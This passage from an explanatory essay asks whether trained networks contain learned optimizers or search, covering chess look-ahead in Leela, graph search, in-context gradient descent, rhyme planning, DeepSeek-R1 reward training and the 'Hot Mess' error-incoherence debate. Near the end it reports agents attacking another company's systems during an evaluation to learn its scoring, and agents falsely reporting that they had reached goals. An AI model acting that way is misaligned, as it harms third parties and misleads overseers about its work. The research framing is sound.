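| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

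By the usual rating formula, the best transformer would score only about 9% against the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million weights raised its rating by just 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that their transformers had learned to approximate Stockfish's judgment well but couldn't match it perfectly, and that closing the gap might take a better design or better training instead of a larger network.

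A network can play very good chess without a tree search around it. The program still does a small search outside the network, running it on each legal move and playing the move with the highest prediction. We can't tell from the ratings whether the network also looks ahead internally. It could have learned excellent heuristics, a compressed version of Stockfish's search, or a mixture of the two.

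### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network on its own. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network doesn't, because heuristics are less likely to be enough to solve these.

In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position that spoils the winning line, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its internal numbers for one square into a run on the original position. If the copied numbers make the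 network less confident in the right move, the network was using information stored at that square.

Replacing a middle layer's numbers for the square where White's second move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares. A probe could also identify White's second move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

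Jenner and colleagues found one route the information takes. An *attention head* is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions, which in Leela are the squares of the board. One head often carries information from the square of White's later move to the square of White's first move. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million, greatly reduced the odds of the correct move in more than 10% of the puzzles.

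This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Search would also require the network to compare different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. Cruz (2025) examined this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that have alternative lines. Disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. The network also used information about the player's moves up to the seventh turn, counting both sides' moves, though the signal was weak by then.

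Cruz's results also show that the mechanism is irregular. One head matters in puzzles where the opponent immediately captures the moved piece, but much less in other puzzles. Probes found some information about the opponent's replies, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network uses it directly. The network's look-ahead may therefore be much narrower than a conventional chess search, which examines replies systematically.

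Leela's policy network was trained to match the moves that a tree search preferred, so it is partly a predictor that copies a planner. Its look-ahead was still learned, since the developers supplied the results of a search and didn't build a search routine into the network. But Leela's example doesn't show that a network rewarded only for winning would have developed the same mechanism.

### When other preferences override the look-ahead

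Even a network that finds the right move by looking ahead may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would choose after each layer. In thousands of difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of those solutions ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. Future moves still had the same kind of influence on the first move, and probes could still read them. But the last layers shifted towards safer play. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

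The network also evaluated the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen, and it rated the first more highly in 97.0% of cases. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared the results would almost always have picked the better move. The network contains the knowledge needed for that comparison but doesn't make it reliably in a single pass.

Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the network's errors. They think the network learned a general preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where it fails.

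Leela's policy network is therefore best described as a collection of heuristics that includes some look-ahead. Several sceptics expected this of a good chess player with a fixed amount of computation. A network that contains a search may not always act on the result, so its behaviour can't be reliably inferred from that one mechanism.

### Finding paths in graphs

A simpler task shows more exactly when training produces a search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a *directed graph* (a set of points joined by one-way links) with no loops, a starting point and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers could generate as many examples as they liked, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure.

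What the network learned depended on its training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues designed examples with an even spread of distances and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of them was nearly perfect on new graphs with up to 41 points. When they trained a network only on searches of up to 12 steps, it also solved searches of 13 and 14 steps but none longer.

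To find out how the successful network did this, researchers changed its internal connections one at a time and recorded the effect. For every point, the network appears to keep a list of the other points that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these lists. If A's list includes B and B's list includes C, the next layer can add C to A's list. The distance covered can double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight. A few layers can therefore search quite far, which weakens the objection that a fixed number of serial steps leaves little room for search.

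But training became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't solve the problem. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues inferred that making transformers bigger won't give them robust search abilities. Their networks were tiny and learned only this task, so it's uncertain whether this conclusion applies to large language models. The experiments do show that ordinary training can fail to find a short search program that the network is able to represent.

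One possible reason is that the examples are too difficult for the network. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a related task, deciding whether two points are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this correctly if no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart. The limit is nine steps with two layers and 27 with three. Training examples within the limit push the network towards the general method, while those beyond it push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has.

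When Ye and colleagues removed the examples that were too large, ordinary transformers also learned the exact method. This qualifies the argument from varied tasks, because harder and more varied examples favour search only while the network can solve them by searching. Beyond that point, the network may learn a heuristic from them and use it on easy cases too.

There is some theoretical evidence that gradient descent can find a search algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training on a suitably symmetrical set of examples produces a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search, writing out each move. This search follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. The paper also contrasts this exact procedure with the approximate, heuristic search that large trained models appear to perform.

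### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers that learn from examples in their input might contain a different kind of optimizer. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that such a transformer can run gradient descent internally. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, von Oswald's group concluded that these transformers are learned optimizers whose objective is to reduce the error of a linear regression.

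The basic idea can be checked by hand on the hidden-number task, where the examples turn 1 into 3.1 and 2 into 6.0 and the network has to do the same to 4. One step of gradient descent multiplies each input by its error, adds up the results and scales the total by a step size. If the network starts with a guess of zero for the hidden number, the errors equal the example answers, so a step size of 0.2 gives a new guess of 0.2 × (1 × 3.1 + 2 × 6.0) = 3.02. The answer for 4 is then 4 × 3.02 = 12.08.

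A single simplified attention layer can do the same calculation. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to measure how well they match, then uses the results to weight the earlier answers. This gives 0.2 × (4 × 1 × 3.1 + 4 × 2 × 6.0), which is also 12.08. More layers can take more steps, each correcting the remaining error.

The match shows that a transformer already has the components needed for gradient descent. But a single layer only applies a formula, as ridge regression does, so the case for calling the network an optimizer is stronger if many layers each reduce the error in turn. Even then, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, reducing a regression error doesn't make the network an agent.

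It is also uncertain whether ordinary language models work this way. Jenner and colleagues noted that studies of this type used models trained specifically for research, on simple tasks that one simple algorithm can solve. A language model learns from text, and the examples in its prompts seldom form a neat regression problem. It may use the same components differently, for instance to recognize a familiar task or copy the answer to a similar example. The finding that a small transformer can learn by gradient descent is therefore stronger evidence that learned optimizers are possible than that a particular language model contains one.

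### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and are trained to predict the next one. This training might not favor models that plan the end of a sentence while writing its beginning. Rhyming poetry can test whether a model plans ahead, because a poet who reaches the last word of a line without preparing for it may find that no rhyme fits.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit". Taufeeque and colleagues caution that the study's explanations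 apply only to the prompts the researchers examined.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tries to clarify what counts as planning here by distinguishing a place in the network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from one that the model uses to write the line. To show use, researchers have to replace the internal numbers at that place with those from a couplet with a different rhyme and check whether the new line uses the other couplet's rhyme. Bush and colleagues took the same precaution with the Sokoban agent.

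*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes *forward planning*, in which the model represents an intended word, such as a rhyme, early, from *backward planning*, in which this representation shapes the words leading up to it. For instance, a model that is going to answer "elephant" should first write "an" rather than "a". The study reports evidence of both kinds of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and its interventions altered both.

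*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports more mixed evidence. The experimenters weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. This changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The experimenters then tested whether the model had also chosen the earlier words of the new line to lead up to the new rhyme. If it had, the new rhyme should have been easier for the model to predict after those words than after the original ones. The new rhyme was about equally easy to predict after both, so the test gave no sign that the model had shaped the line to fit it.

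Rhyme planning is good evidence that a model controls its output over several words, because the model settles on a rhyme and writes towards it. It is weaker evidence of search, because a model that is merely uncertain about a later word would also represent more than one possibility, as Claude does with its two candidates. To show that Claude searches, researchers would need to find it rating the candidates, for example by how naturally a line could lead to each, and choosing the one it rates highest.

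## Language models trained by reward

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes without writing notes first. Many newer language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them by rewarding correct answers to large numbers of problems. These models come closer to the conditions in the argument for learned optimizers than the small networks in earlier experiments did, because the problems are varied, the score depends on the outcome, the training runs are enormous, and the model has a memory it can write to.

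### Why writing helps

Vendrov's objection to learned search was that a network has a fixed number of serial steps, 50 in his example. A transformer runs through its layers once per token, so an answer it gives immediately gets 50 steps. But each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so if it first writes 1,000 tokens of notes, it can do up to 50,000 steps in sequence. A map reader that could get only 50 squares from the start can write down its position and continue from there.

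Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 391. It may not manage this in one pass, but it can write out divisions by 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, which all leave a remainder, and then by 17, which goes in exactly 23 times. Its notes record which numbers it has tried, and it stops when there is no remainder. This is a search with an explicit criterion, although no single pass does more than one division. If anything here counts as an optimizer, it is the network together with its notes.

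However, the last layer's results can reach the first layer of the next pass only through the token the model writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. To use the extra steps, the model must have learned to write out its search in words.

### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek also published in *Nature*, describes an attempt to teach this by reward alone. DeepSeek started with a base model, meaning a network trained only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A short instruction told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. The result was a model called R1-Zero. (R1 itself went through further stages, including training on examples of readable reasoning.)

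The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked by comparing it with the known result or, for code, by running tests. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, this part was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other part was for putting the reasoning in the right place, and neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

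The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Training scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the formatting reward, if four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The whole run used about 5.3 million answers.

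During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of another set of mathematics problems. Its answers also became steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had apparently been lowering accuracy, as one would expect if the model was using the extra serial computation.

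The reasoning included more checking and more changes of approach. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because longer answers contain more words of every kind, and a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

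One of DeepSeek's own examples shows the difficulty. The model has to solve the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait" and says it will re-evaluate the problem step by step. Its second attempt also begins by squaring both sides. The model has detected a problem and gone back, which are parts of a search, but it hasn't tried anything different yet.

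### What the reward adds

The base model had already learned a good deal about reasoning from its training text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek's researchers, this let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

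In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues studied four habits that a model may have before reinforcement learning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that already tended to do these things improved much more through reinforcement learning. Models that lacked the habits also improved substantially under reward after a small amount of extra training on them. The researchers concluded that the habits are a cause of the improvement.

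This fits the earlier point about reachability, because training by reward can reinforce backtracking only if the model already backtracks sometimes. These models had learned to backtrack from text, much of it written by people working through problems. The search in their reasoning therefore comes partly from modelling people, one of the three ways a program can come to contain an optimizer.

Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that base models could already produce the reasoning their trained versions used, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training methods gave similar results. A model could acquire new patterns of reasoning by *distillation*, which means learning from another model's output.

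A score based on one attempt per problem would hide the fact that training can remove solutions the base model found only rarely. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 200, and the trained model solves it in nine out of ten. The trained model looks far better on a single attempt, but if each gets 1,000 attempts, both will almost certainly solve it. A different problem that the base model solved once in 500 attempts may have become impossible for the trained model, because training made the model too unlikely to try the unusual approach the problem needs.

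Adding an ability is not clearly distinct from selecting one, though. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct choices in a row. A model that gets each one right half the time will finish the proof about once in a million attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time will finish it in 36% of attempts. The proof was "already in" the first model only in the sense that someone could have found it by generating about a million attempts and checking them. The narrowing is harder to explain away, because it means that training had a drawback as well as a benefit.

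*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which presents tasks in a planned order. The order could matter because training by group comparison needs a correct answer in the group to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 0.16% chance of containing a correct one. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%.

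Reward for correct answers favoured policies that check and backtrack over policies that answer at once. Whether reward creates these habits or selects them makes little difference to the claim about learned optimizers, since a base optimizer is a selection process. But these experiments can't show that reward would produce a search in a network that had never learned from human writing.

### How systematic is the written search?

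A good search keeps track of what it has tried, discards failures and moves on. Language models seem to do this rather badly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how often "Wait" appeared in the reasoning of Qwen3 models, relative to the length of the reasoning. On difficult science questions, this frequency had no clear relation to how consistent the models' errors were. On general-knowledge questions, errors were less consistent where "Wait" was more frequent, which may mean that the models reconsidered their answers too often.

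Hägele and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues, who found that removing failed attempts from models' reasoning made the models more accurate. Failed attempts seem to bias the steps that follow, because a model can't erase what it has written and the failed attempt stays in its input. In Demski's terms, written reasoning is therefore partly selection and partly control.

The amount of searching also doesn't always match what a problem needs. R1 generally writes more for harder problems, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still reasons excessively about some simple questions. The written search is real but untidy, and is probably closer to a person thinking aloud than to a chess engine's tree search.

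### Scattered errors

The main argument of *The Hot Mess of AI* is that capable models may be poor optimizers for a long time. Its authors asked what a model's failures look like across repeated attempts at the same task. If it always makes the same mistake, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it makes a different mistake each time, it is hard to say that it is pursuing anything. They split the error accordingly:

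error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average.

Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 27 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If it passes in only three attempts, the error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81, and the error-incoherence is 10%. For a single pass-or-fail test, the measure equals the pass rate, so it can't distinguish three unrelated slips from three identical acts of sabotage. The version for multiple-choice questions is more informative because it depends on whether the model keeps choosing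 the same wrong option.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In a blog post, the researchers wrote that their most robust finding was that variance dominates on long tasks. Because harder tasks also take longer, they compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but about the same accuracy.

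*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. The effect would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models. The correlation with length still stands, but its cause is uncertain.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The abstract emphasizes the "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this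 depends on how one weighs the experiments. He also made a weaker claim, which the data support, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

Critics also questioned what the ratio means. RobertM pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely "incoherent" but hardly ever fails. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to act at random, so a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

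The measure's main limitation here is that it compares separate attempts. One author conceded in the comments that they had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. A program can search hard for an answer and, because it samples its ideas at random, reach a different wrong answer each time. High variance would be evidence against a stable hidden goal because, as a commenter who defended the paper argued, a capable optimizer with the wrong objective should usually fail in the same direction. High variance is much weaker evidence about whether the model searches.

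### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes an experiment on learned optimizers. Hägele and colleagues used an ordinary optimizer to minimize a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others, from 20,000 random starting points. At every step, the optimizer moved exactly 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. The transformers wrote the numbers out digit by digit.

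In the test, each transformer followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks stayed on the correct path for longer and ended closer to the minimum. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues inferred that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

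An optimizer that always moves by 0.005 can't settle at the minimum. In one dimension, if it starts 0.012 to the right of the minimum, it moves to 0.007, then to 0.002, and then alternates between −0.003 and 0.002 forever. From many starting points, the final positions would scatter on both sides of the minimum and average out close to it. Almost all of the remaining error would therefore be variance, even for a perfect copy of the optimizer, so some of the trend in larger networks may come from copying the optimizer well.

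The networks also didn't need to become optimizers. The steepest downhill direction depends only on the current position, so a network can learn a rule that maps positions to steps without representing the height of the bowl or comparing options. Such a network is a controller trained to imitate an optimizer. Because training scored each predicted step and never the final position, the experiment doesn't test what a base optimizer returns when it rewards outcomes.

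RobertM similarly argued that the smaller networks missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the path, which is different from tending to go somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he didn't understand the distinction, since inability can also produce a tendency. He may be right that the cause is unimportant for predicting errors, but inferring what a network aims at requires knowing whether it would have hit the target if it could.

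### Are optimizers too rare to find?

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect few optimizers. They described a language model as a *dynamical system*, one whose state changes step by step according to a rule. They wrote that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board.

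The argument leaves out approximate optimizers, as a simple dynamical system shows. The system repeatedly halves a number and adds a constant c. The number settles at 2c, so it reaches a target of zero only if c is exactly zero. If c is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, that outcome has probability zero. But c has a 1 in 200 chance of falling within 0.005 of zero, which is close enough for the number to settle within 0.01 of the target. Only perfect optimizers have measure zero in this system, and nobody expects training to produce a perfect one.

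With four such numbers, each with its own constant, a random draw gets all of them within 0.01 of their targets only about once in 1.6 billion tries. But if a training process measures the errors and halves all four constants in every round, it gets them all that close after eight rounds, even if they all start at 1. The rarity of a system under random sampling is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find for a search that receives useful feedback.

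RobertM responded similarly, quoting an answer from the language model Claude Opus 4.5. According to that answer, systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because developers don't pick them at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, saying the point was that almost every property people want in such a system is equally rare, and that developers have to work for all of them. He also expected models to act more like optimizers of their training targets as they get smarter, and said the open question was what their remaining failures would look like.

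This leaves little disagreement about whether training can return an optimizer. The argument for learned optimizers does not depend on their being common among random programs. The remaining objection is the earlier one about reachability. In the example with four constants, every round brings steady improvement, but a partly built search may not.

### Agents on long tasks

Developers now use these models as *agents*, which take many actions in a row with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated in 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to find out how the evaluation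 scored them. To do such things, an agent must keep many actions directed at a result and often recover from setbacks.

Other agents are much less consistent. In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents could carry out various complex tasks but frequently reported that they had achieved goals when they hadn't. One agent declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who addressed it. Another agent, judged only by the outcome, seemed to have resisted a trick by verifying things carefully, but it had checked a possibly compromised account by asking the account itself.

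Persistence is evidence that a system controls an outcome, but control doesn't require an internal search. For example, a coding agent may keep editing a program until it passes all its tests. Its network may compare possible edits, or it may follow learned rules, such as which line to change after a given error message. If the software around the network runs the tests and prompts it again after each failure, even a network with no goal of its own will persist. The whole system then searches by an explicit criterion, which is in the tests rather than in the network.

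An agent may represent a goal only because the user's prompt states one, and drop it when the prompt changes. It could still be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, with an objective that lasts for one task. It would be quite different from a network that learned an objective in training and brings it to every task, although the two could behave identically as long as the prompt's goal matches the trained objective.

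Researchers have to intervene to tell these cases apart. They can change the instructions halfway through, replace the tests, or put the agent in a situation where its usual rules fail but a planner would find another way. They can also edit the written plan and check whether the agent's actions change with it, much as Bush and colleagues did with the plans inside the Sokoban network. If the actions stay the same, the text did not guide them, and researchers have to look for an objective in the network's activations instead.
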